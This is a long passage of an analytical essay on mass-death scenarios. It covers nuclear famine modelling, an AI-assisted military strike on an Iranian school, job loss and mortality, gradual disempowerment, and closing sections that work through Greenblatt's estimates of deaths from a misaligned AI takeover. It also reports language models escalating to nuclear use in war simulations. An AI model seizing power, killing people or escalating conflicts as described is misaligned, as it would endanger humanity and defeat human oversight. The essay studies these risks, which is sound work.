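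The disagreement matters for relief. If there is enough food, giving money to labourers lets them buy it. If there isn't, the money raises prices and moves the hunger to other people, so food has to come from outside. Bowbrick (1986), in *The Causes of Famine*, argued that officials in 1943 looked for hoarded rice when they should have been importing more. A larger shortage would help explain why so many people died, but it would not undermine Sen's account of who starved, because occupation would still explain much of that.

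### Famine after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could cause the food supply to collapse. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) models the effect on harvests and fisheries in six scenarios. The first five are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between the United States and Russia that also involves their allies.

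| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People who would starve by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 (larger) | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 (larger still) | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

For every person the weapons killed, 9 to 18 would starve, many of them in countries that took no part in the war. To get these figures, Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade stops and that people eat half of the crops now fed to livestock. They then divided each country's food so that as many people as possible received the minimum needed to survive and the rest received nothing. A real government would probably share food less efficiently. The model does not identify who would go without,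 but Sen's account suggests that it would be people with nothing to exchange for food.

In the smaller wars, countries that normally export food could feed themselves by keeping it at home. Countries that import much of their food, including many in Africa and the Middle East, would lose those imports even if their own harvests held up. The largest war would remove much of the exporters' advantage, because the cold would be worst in the middle and high latitudes, where most exporters lie. Global calorie production from crops would fall by about 90% within three or four years, and people would starve in large numbers in the United States, Russia, Europe and China. Australia does best in the model, partly because it already grows far more wheat than its people eat and the wheat there tolerates the cooling. Xia and colleagues expect that many refugees would try to reach it.

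Jehn and colleagues (2025) later examined the assumption that trade stops. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, they modelled the war that produces 37 million tonnes of soot and let trade adjust to the smaller harvests. Most countries still lost 50% to 100% of their imports of the main crops, chiefly because the large exporters had little left to sell. They also modelled a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, which reduces yields more evenly because farms everywhere lose fertiliser, fuel and machinery. In that scenario, most countries lost 25% to 50% of their imports. A long infrastructure failure could therefore cause hunger even where few people depend on electricity at home.

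Rivers and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about substitute foods. Their model of the most severe scenario, in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, suggests that people could prevent most of the starvation by rationing stored food, slaughtering livestock early, and quickly expanding production of foods that need little sunlight or warmth, such as seaweed and sugar made from wood. This depends on countries continuing to trade, but governments that fear famine often ban exports. The factories for making sugar from wood are also mostly in richer countries, so poor importers would need something to trade for it.

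The amount of soot is also uncertain. *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) simulated the fires from a war with 100 weapons and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause lasting cooling. If this is right, the estimate of 255 million people starving is far too high. Xia and colleagues' results are better read as estimates of what a given amount of soot would do than as a forecast of any particular war.

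### The strike on the school in Minab

AI already helps militaries choose targets. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military use, and the software company Palantir became its main industry partner after Google left, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (CSIS). When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces used the resulting Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and 13,000 in the first month.

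On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 female teachers. United Nations investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Klare's article puts the toll at over 170. The dead were mostly children and women, whereas the victims of most direct violence in war are largely adult men.

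The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. The building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target, Just Security reports. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but the note went into a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports.

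Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. According to 凤凰网's summary, Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the unreleased review cited cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

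Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people from the start. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg has reported that Maven recommended the site, while retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Both could be true, since a person can approve a recommendation without having the time or information to find what is wrong with it.

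The Pentagon could settle some of this but has not published its findings. In October it planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), and O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased. The UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, because those forces had recklessly failed to update their information or confirm that the building was a military target (Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026)).

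The strike shows that a military with advanced targeting software can still destroy a school because of a record that was about ten years out of date. It can't show whether AI makes such errors more or less common, because that would require knowing how many of the 13,000 targets were mistakes and how many mistakes the same officers would have made without Maven. Militaries made terrible errors before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators attributed the shootdown to human error under pressure.

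### Whether better targeting spares civilians

Errors like these are the starting point of the case for using AI in targeting. Software doesn't tire or panic, and it can compare thousands of satellite images that analysts don't have time to look at. The photographs from 2018 showed bright walls and a football pitch, so a system that checked every target against recent images might well have saved the children in Minab. Central Command seems to have drawn a similar lesson. After the strike, it tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

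Greater accuracy may not reduce deaths if it also leads to more strikes. The number of mistaken strikes is

mistaken strikes = number of strikes × error rate

To use invented numbers, an army that attacks 300 targets without AI and gets 2% of them wrong makes six mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army attack 1,000 targets in the same time, the army makes ten. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armies currently use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. In Iran, the two sides were still fighting nine months later, so the faster campaign has not saved lives by ending the war sooner, as a defender of AI might argue it would.

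Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, objected to how armies buy and use AI, a different problem that they could correct. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures will repeat those errors faster. Armies rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, so developers don't build them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* similarly says analysts should know when to question a recommendation, though that would be hard to do for 1,000 targets a day.

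Even perfectly accurate strikes can cause many indirect deaths. If AI helped an army find the transformers and pumping stations that a city most depends on, the army could destroy them without hitting any houses, but residents would face the dangers of a long loss of power and water. A count of direct civilian deaths would leave out any deaths from the outage and make the attack seem less harmful than it was.

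AI may also reduce deaths among soldiers without increasing civilian deaths. Suppose a war would kill 1,000 of the attacker's soldiers, 4,000 of the defender's and 5,000 civilians. If the attacker replaced all its soldiers with machines, civilians' share of the deaths would rise from 50% to 56%. The more serious concern is that governments might go to war more often if their own soldiers were safe. The additional deaths would then be among the other side's soldiers and civilians.

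### Escalation, and rich and poor states

AI could also make a war larger than either side intended. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An officer whose AI system recommended an immediate response might have less time or confidence to question it. But a better system might not have raised the alarm.

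Experiments give some reason for concern. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and real leaders have advisers and opponents who can make them reconsider. The presidents of the United States and China also agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this would not prevent an AI system from misinforming those humans about what the other side was doing.

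Whether AI would shift deaths from rich states to poor ones depends on who is fighting. The shift is likely when a rich state with advanced AI attacks a poorer one, because the rich state can keep its soldiers out of range while the poorer one suffers the strikes and most of the hunger and disease that follow. The Minab strike fits this pattern, but one strike isn't enough to establish it.

In a war between rich nuclear powers, their cities would be the main targets, and in Xia and colleagues' largest scenario their harvests would fail too. Their people could therefore die at higher rates than people in parts of the southern hemisphere. A smaller nuclear war elsewhere would do most of its damage through food shortages, and most people in rich exporting countries would probably have enough to eat. In importing countries, people without land or savings would be the most likely to starve, as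 in Bengal.

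## Mass job loss and workers' loss of bargaining power

In the Bengal famine, farm labourers starved because their wages bought less and less rice. AI could also leave people unable to support themselves by working, but by reducing demand for their work rather than raising the price of food. Economic upheaval can kill many people even in countries at peace, as it did when the Soviet Union collapsed.

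### Deaths after the Soviet collapse

Deaths in Russia rose by 40% between 1990 and 1994, and men's life expectancy fell from 64.2 to 57.6 years, according to Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller. Women's life expectancy fell less, and *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* puts it at 71.7 years in 1994, compared with 73.8 a decade earlier.

Estimates of the death toll differ widely. *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?* (Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues, 2021) cites a UNICEF figure of 3.26 million excess deaths in Eastern Europe between 1990 and 1999. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017), gives 7 million for the former Soviet states alone in just the first half of the decade. The two figures must be based on very different estimates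 of normal deaths. Choosing a baseline is difficult because a campaign against alcohol had lowered death rates in the late 1980s, so using those years makes the 1990s look worse.

Working-age men suffered the most deaths. The rate of premature death among Russian men rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, and Latvia's rose almost as much, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. Infant mortality fell, and *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016* did not find that infants and old people died first, as they often do in times of turmoil. Mortality also varied with social position. *Social factors and increase in mortality in Russia in the 1990s* reports that mortality among the least educated men rose by almost 75% from its mid-1980s level.

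### Alcohol and privatisation

Heavy drinking was the most immediate cause. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* (Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues, 2020) compared yearly changes in life expectancy with yearly changes in deaths from alcohol poisoning. Alcohol poisoning accounts for less than 2% of deaths, but its rate indicates how common dangerous drinking is. For men between 1984 and 2003, the correlation was −0.95. A rise of 10 poisoning deaths per 100,000 men went with a loss of about 1.3 years of life expectancy, far more than the poisonings alone could cause. Heavy drinking also leads to deaths from heart disease, accidents and violence.

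Researchers disagree about why Russians drank more. *The Gorbachev anti-alcohol campaign and Russia's mortality crisis* attributes a large share of the deaths to the end of the campaign, which ran from 1985 to 1988. The regions that drank most beforehand had the largest fall in deaths during the campaign and the largest rise afterwards, as would be expected if the campaign had merely postponed many deaths. If so, the move to capitalism caused fewer of the deaths than it appears to have caused.

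Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues reran that analysis and found that the pattern came from Russia's Far East. It disappeared in the other regions, where about 80% of Russians live. Their choice of regions is open to question because it was based partly on which ones influenced the result most. But they also point to Hungary, where the death rate among people aged 35 to 39 was 45% higher in 1994 than in 1988, even though the country had no such campaign in the 1980s.

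The two explanations are compatible. Danilova and colleagues describe cheap alcohol becoming available almost overnight, just as people were losing their jobs, savings and months of unpaid wages. Cheap vodka would have done less harm in a stable country, and the upheaval would probably have killed fewer people if vodka had been expensive.

A narrower dispute concerns the speed of privatisation. *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) compared post-communist countries between 1989 and 2002. It counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms to private owners within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to insiders. Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8% rise in death rates among working-age men (95% interval 7.9% to 17.7%) and with much higher male unemployment. Where more than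 45% of people belonged to a church, union or other social organisation, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant.

*Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (Earle and Gehlbach, 2010) tried to reproduce the reported link between mass privatisation and higher mortality in the former Soviet countries, the only group in which it had appeared. Earle and Gehlbach corrected how the data marked the start of mass privatisation, allowed a year or two for the policy to affect deaths, and controlled for each country's long-term mortality trend. Any one of these changes weakened the correlation substantially, and any two removed it. Their longer paper, *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2010), found no effect in Russian regions in the early 1990s and little support for the idea that privatisation had caused deaths through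 unemployment.

Azarova, Irdam and colleagues tried to settle the question with data on individuals. They matched ten Russian towns whose main employer was privatized quickly with ten similar towns where privatization was gradual. Interviewers then asked residents about relatives who had lived there in the 1990s. The death rate among working-age men was 13% higher in the quickly privatized towns, with an interval from 1% to 26%.

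That result is weaker than the sample of 12,086 men suggests. All the men in a town depended on the same factory and the same clinic, so the comparison rests on 20 towns, and the interval only just excludes no effect. The study's figures also give little support to unemployment as the cause, because about 13% of the men in both kinds of town were out of work in the 1990s. The loss of services, the study's other explanation, fits better. The big state factories had provided housing, health care and child care. New owners stopped providing these services, and town governments with large deficits could not replace them. Fast privatisation may well have killed people, but the evidence that the wider upheaval did so is much stronger.

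### Death rates after a layoff

To find out how much job loss contributes by itself, researchers need to study people who lose their jobs in a society that otherwise keeps functioning. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) used earnings records from Pennsylvania, where many steelworks and other factories cut staff in the early 1980s. It matched the records of men who had stayed with one employer from 1974 to 1979 with death records up to 2006.

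The records do not distinguish resignations from layoffs. Sullivan and von Wachter therefore counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's workforce was then at least 30% below its peak. One worker's illness is unlikely to cause a firm to shrink that much, so ill health should not explain the layoffs. They also excluded men who died in the year of the layoff, because a man who died while employed would otherwise have counted as displaced.

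In the year after losing their jobs, displaced men died at a rate 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, their death rate was still 10% to 15% higher than expected. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

A firm might have laid off its least healthy workers first. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared whole firms, counting both the men who stayed and those who left, and got consistent results. The bigger doubt is whether Pennsylvania was typical. It was in a severe recession, and the men had lost unusually stable jobs, so the effect on the average laid-off worker may be smaller. Too few women had such long service for the study to include them.

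These findings can be consistent with evidence that national death rates often fall in a recession. Most people keep their jobs in a recession, and some may have more time to look after themselves. A fall in deaths among this large group can outweigh a rise among the smaller group who lose their careers.

### From lost pay to lost life

Lower pay probably accounts for much of the lasting harm. The displaced men in Pennsylvania earned about 40% less than expected in the first year and about 15% less after eleven years. Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that lower pay could explain 50% to 75% of the long-term rise in mortality, and less regular pay another 20% to 25%. These estimates rest on correlations between pay and death rates in their data, but men who lost more pay did have larger increases in mortality.

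In the United States, losing a job often means losing health insurance. The Pennsylvania records don't include insurance status, so the share of deaths caused by losing coverage is unknown. Universal coverage avoids this problem, although medical care can only partly help a patient who has started to drink heavily.

Drugs can do the same kind of damage as alcohol. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality in the United States* (Venkataramani and colleagues, 2020) found that five years after a car plant closed, opioid overdose deaths were 85% higher than expected from counties whose plants had stayed open. Opioids were unusually easy to get in those years, much as vodka was in Russia, so the same closures might have killed fewer people at another time.

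Job loss also affects workers' families. Stevens lists divorce and fewer births among the effects, along with worse health and schooling for displaced workers' children. *In Sickness and in Health*, by Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, describes effects on partners' health. A count of deaths among workers therefore leaves out some of the harm.

A welfare state can interrupt this process by replacing income and paying for care. The Pennsylvania study offers some evidence for this, since layoffs had little effect on the mortality of men near retirement age. These men could soon draw pensions and use Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. They also had fewer years of earnings left to lose, so these benefits may not fully explain the result.

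Results from Europe are mixed. Sullivan and von Wachter cite studies that found higher mortality after job loss in Sweden and Norway but not in Finland. In the Netherlands, which has universal health insurance and generous benefits, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* found that a firm's closure raised older men's risk of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, with evidence pointing to stress and lifestyle changes as causes. Finland lost most of its Soviet trade in the early 1990s and its unemployment rate rose from about 3% to more than 16%, but life expectancy kept increasing. A welfare state therefore seems able to prevent a crisis as large as Russia's, even if it can't protect every worker.

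A government can do this only while it has money. Russian towns lost company services just when their own budgets were failing. If AI replaced much of a country's paid work, its government could also face rising needs and falling revenue.

### AI and employment in 2026

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. According to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. Announced cuts that employers blamed on AI also fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to a firm that tracks layoffs.

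Layoff figures may miss some job losses, because a company can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

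New graduates should be among the first to suffer if AI is closing off entry-level work, but Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in their unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with other groups of workers. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, cite a similar puzzle from Denmark, where young people's jobs declined in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no more in firms that had adopted it than in others.

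Karger and colleagues also asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters what they expected. Most foresaw changes close to past trends. In a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the experts expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would be responsible for about half of that decline, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. Economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth in this scenario.

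The Pennsylvania results allow a rough estimate of what 10 million lost jobs might mean in lives. If the workers would normally die at a rate of 4 per 1,000 a year, as the men in Pennsylvania did in the late 1980s, then

first-year excess deaths ≈ 10 million × 0.004 × (0.5 to 1.0) = 20,000 to 40,000

After that, there would be perhaps 4,000 to 6,000 extra deaths a year. The number could be lower, since many of those jobs would disappear as people retired. It could also be much higher, because most displaced steelworkers eventually found other work, and such work may not exist if AI can do nearly everything.

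Forecasts of 10 million lost jobs may also be too low for a scenario that extreme. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so even very fast progress would not resolve their disagreement. They mention a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from widespread use of AI to displaced workers who can't afford basic needs.

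### Office workers, poor countries and tax revenue

Office workers in rich countries may well lose work first. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman sees employment weakening in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. An employer also saves more by replacing a person who earns $60,000 than one who earns $6,000. But these office workers won't necessarily suffer the most. An accountant in Toronto probably has savings, public health insurance and unemployment benefits. The accountant may also take a job that would otherwise have gone to someone with less education, passing part of the loss to people with less protection.

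Workers in poor countries are safer only as long as AI costs more than their wages. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines worked in call centres and similar businesses in 2024, doing tasks that clients already bought from abroad. If an AI system that did the same work fell in price from $20,000 a year to $3,000, Filipino workers earning $6,000 would go from cheaper than the software to twice as expensive.

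Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that an American company pays a Manila call centre $10 million a year, of which $6 million goes to 1,000 employees, and then switches to an AI service that costs $1 million. If the Philippines collected 20% of those wages in income and sales taxes, it would lose $1.2 million a year and have 1,000 more people to support. The American company would save $9 million, and US corporate tax at 21% would take $1.9 million of that. The savings would be enough to compensate the workers, but the tax on them would go to the US government rather than the Philippine government.

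Countries that sell cheap factory labour face the same problem if robots become good enough. Karger and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz that AI concentrates profits in the most developed economies and weakens the route by which poorer countries grew quickly in the 20th century. AI does create some work in poor countries, such as labelling data. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and well-being and found that very few looked at AI's supply chain. The few that did described much of this labour as precarious.

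Rich countries' budgets could suffer too, since income taxes and social contributions bring in about half of tax revenue in the average developed country. Suppose wages make up 60 of a national income of 100 and profits the other 40, and the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%:

revenue = 0.30 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 24

If AI raised national income to 120 but cut wages to 40, profits would be 80:

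revenue = 0.30 × 40 + 0.15 × 80 = 24

The economy would be a fifth larger, but the government would have no extra money to support the larger number of people without work. It could solve this by taxing profits more heavily, if the profits stayed in the country and their owners could not block the tax. A country with no AI firms would have much less to tax.

### Wages after the Black Death

Some historians' work suggests that survivors of a catastrophe might at least live in a more equal society. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Walter Scheidel argued that only four kinds of event have greatly reduced inequality: wars that mobilise whole populations, violent revolutions, the collapse of states, and very lethal epidemics. He also argued that peaceful reform seldom reduced inequality as much, and that inequality usually rose again once stability returned.

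The Black Death is Scheidel's main example of an epidemic. Plague killed much of the workforce but left the fields and tools intact. Landowners then had to compete for the workers who remained, which pushed wages up, while rents fell because there were fewer tenants. In a simple model where land and labour contribute equally to output,

wage is proportional to √(land ÷ workers)

If 40% of workers die, the wage rises by 29% (a factor of √(1 ÷ 0.6)), and the rent on each field falls by 23%.

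The actual gain in England was larger but took longer. Food prices stayed high for about a generation, so pay bought little more at first. By the middle of the 15th century, after several more outbreaks of plague, labourers' real wages had roughly doubled. Parliament had tried to prevent this with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, which ordered people to work at pre-plague wages, but employers who needed a harvest brought in often paid more.

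Labor scarcity did not help workers everywhere. In much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually responded by binding peasants to the land. In Egypt, a military elite kept control of the countryside, and rural people seem to have gained little. Workers did better where they could refuse an offer and move to another village, so their gains depended on political power as well as on how scarce they were.

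### When machines can replace the dead

After a catastrophe in a world with advanced AI, employers might be able to replace dead workers with machines. The wage could then rise only to the cost of a machine that did the same job:

wage = the lower of (scarcity wage, cost of the machine)

In the example above, a wage of 100 rises to 129 after 40% of workers die. If a machine can do the work for 110, the wage rises only to 110, and surviving workers get about a third of that gain. If the machine can do it for 60, the wage was already 60 before the catastrophe and stays there afterwards, so survivors gain nothing from the deaths.

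English landlords had a limited version of this option. They turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture, which needs far fewer workers. Wages still rose, because sheep could replace only some of what labourers produced. AI might also be unable to do some jobs, such as nursing or repair work, and pay for those jobs could still rise after a disaster. Scheidel's mechanism fails completely only if machines can do almost all paid work.

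Workers' bargaining power also depends on what the catastrophe destroys. An epidemic would leave data centres and robots intact, as plague left the fields, so owners could keep producing with fewer people if they had enough technicians. A war or cyberattack that wrecked power stations and chip factories would make machines scarce as well, and people who could farm or mend a pump might become more valuable. Wages may therefore be less likely to rise after an AI-assisted epidemic than after a long infrastructure failure, though survivors of the infrastructure failure would also have much less to buy.

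War reduced inequality in the 20th century partly for political reasons. Governments that conscripted millions of men taxed the rich heavily to pay for the fighting, and promised pensions, housing and health care to people whose cooperation they needed. If drones and software did most of the fighting, a government would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

### If states and firms no longer need workers

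In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this concern from wartime to society in general. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system rebels or suddenly becomes much more capable. These institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. A firm needs workers who could strike and customers who could buy elsewhere. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse an order.

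AI could remove these needs one at a time. Companies that automate have lower costs, so competition pushes others to follow. As wages shrink, the state depends more on taxes from AI firms and has more reason to please them than to please unemployed citizens. Those firms can spend profits on lobbying and media, which makes it harder for voters to change course. Each step might look sensible to the people taking it, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the steps could reinforce each other until people can no longer reverse them, an outcome they regard as an existential catastrophe.

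Oil-rich countries support the argument only in part. Equatorial Guinea's government earns large sums from oil but has left most of its people poor. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, saves the money for its citizens. Qatar is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it provides generously for its small number of citizens, whose labour it doesn't need, while giving few rights to the migrants who do most of the work. Legal membership and existing institutions seem to matter at least as much as economic usefulness.

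Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work but vote in large numbers, and democracies spend heavily on them. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could answer that workers pay for pensions and expect to receive them later, so retired people still benefit from workers' bargaining power. Nobody has seen how a democracy would behave if most of its voters had no bargaining power as workers.

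*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection to these gradual scenarios, which is that they assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress, since firms would lose customers and angry voters could demand limits on AI while their votes still counted. But these pressures might not be enough to interrupt it if firms could sell mainly to each other and to the rich, or if each government feared falling behind its rivals.

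If AI made an economy many times richer, a small tax could pay for a decent income for everyone. At the 18% annual growth in Korinek's model, output would double about every four years. People who relied on that income would still depend on whoever controlled it. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, argues for keeping people employed instead, with gains from AI funding jobs in care, education and public services. Tight job markets give workers other offers and let them demand better conditions, as he says in an essay that Irwin and Brown quote. But workers in publicly funded jobs would have less independence than workers whom private employers need, because a later government could cut the funding.

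A government would probably look after its own citizens first, whatever policy it chose. People in countries without AI firms would have the weakest claim to help, because they can't vote for the governments able to tax those firms.

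## An AI takeover that leaves survivors

People who lose their jobs to AI can at least hope that a government will tax the firms that profit. In an AI takeover, no human government would have that power, and people's survival would depend largely on what the AI systems did. Many people assume that a takeover would kill everyone, while others think it could kill a large part of humanity and spare the rest.

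Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues for the second view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt guesses that if *misaligned* AI systems (ones that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions) took over, about half of all living people would die and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The notes are most useful for showing which assumptions lead to a high or low death toll.

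### Three causes of death

Some people would die in the takeover itself. Killing many people might help AI systems seize power or keep it, and earlier failed attempts could kill more. Greenblatt expects weaker systems to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning by other means. But sparing people might help AI systems keep human allies they still needed.

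In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt pointed out that human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Other commenters replied that coup leaders want a population to rule and countries to trade with, while an AI system might want neither. Greenblatt answered that AI systems could build up control slowly, and that mass killing early on would only provoke a stronger response.

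AI systems that had already taken over could kill people without hostility. If they built factories and power plants as fast as possible, they might boil the oceans with waste heat or use up living things for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks this industrial expansion would kill everyone unless the AI systems had a reason to prevent those deaths.

AI systems could also end up with goals that concern humans in particular, because training exposes them to a great deal of material about humans. They might be able to achieve some of these goals only by killing people or altering them beyond recognition, which Greenblatt counts as death if the person did not consent to it. He considers goals of this kind unlikely.

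### Why a slight motive might be enough

Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because protecting people from industrial expansion would take very few of the AI systems' resources. The systems could expand at full speed until they were able to build shelters, then pause while they moved people in. The delay would probably be less than a month. Distant galaxies are always passing out of reach as the universe expands, so the systems would lose some resources by waiting, but probably well under a billionth of the total. A system willing to give up a billionth of its resources for human survival would therefore have enough reason to protect people.

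AI systems' willingness to keep humans alive could come from their own goals or from trade. Aliens that the systems met later might reward them for having kept humans alive. Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, in which two parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. When asked, Greenblatt tentatively attributed 60% of the case to trade and 40% to the AI systems' own goals.

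An AI system with a motive to keep people alive might still fail to do so. An impatient system might not accept even a month's delay. Several systems racing each other might be unable to agree on a pause, and one that stopped to build shelters could lose a large share of its resources to the others. A system might also neglect the task, much as human organisations neglect tasks that need few resources but have little to do with their main work.

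A slight motive to keep people alive would do little to prevent the other two causes of death. A system willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people would probably kill a billion of them if that made a takeover noticeably safer. Survival might also be grim, because the ways of keeping people alive that take the fewest resources include sheltering them on a ruined planet and storing digital copies of their brains. Greenblatt counts a digital copy as survival only if the person would accept it after reflection.

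### How the estimate adds up

Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85%, and the chance that one of the exceptions defeats it at 20%. Together these give

0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

as the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt then adjusts for stronger motives, which would overcome some of the exceptions, and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

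| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AI systems that want to kill people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not kill everyone | 25% of people on average | 5% |

If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

which Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt estimates that 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of humanity killed is

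0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 51%

Greenblatt doesn't show where the 35% comes from, but the other figures imply something close to it. In cases without extinction, they suggest average losses of about 16% from expansion, 21% from the takeover and perhaps 3% from AI systems that want to kill. To survive, a person would have to escape all three, so the combined loss is 1 − (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97), or about 36%.

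By these numbers, about half of the expected deaths would happen in cases that leave survivors. In a world of eight billion people, that is an average of roughly two billion deaths that an assessment covering only extinction would leave out. The 35% is also an average, so it could mean that about a third of people die in every case, or that nearly everyone dies in a third of the cases and hardly anyone in the rest.

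Greenblatt later raised these estimates in the comments, to about a 35% chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity and about a 25% chance that it causes something like extinction. Using the 25% figure in the calculation above raises the overall chance of extinction to about 32%. Greenblatt attributes much of the change to uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

### The case that nobody would be spared

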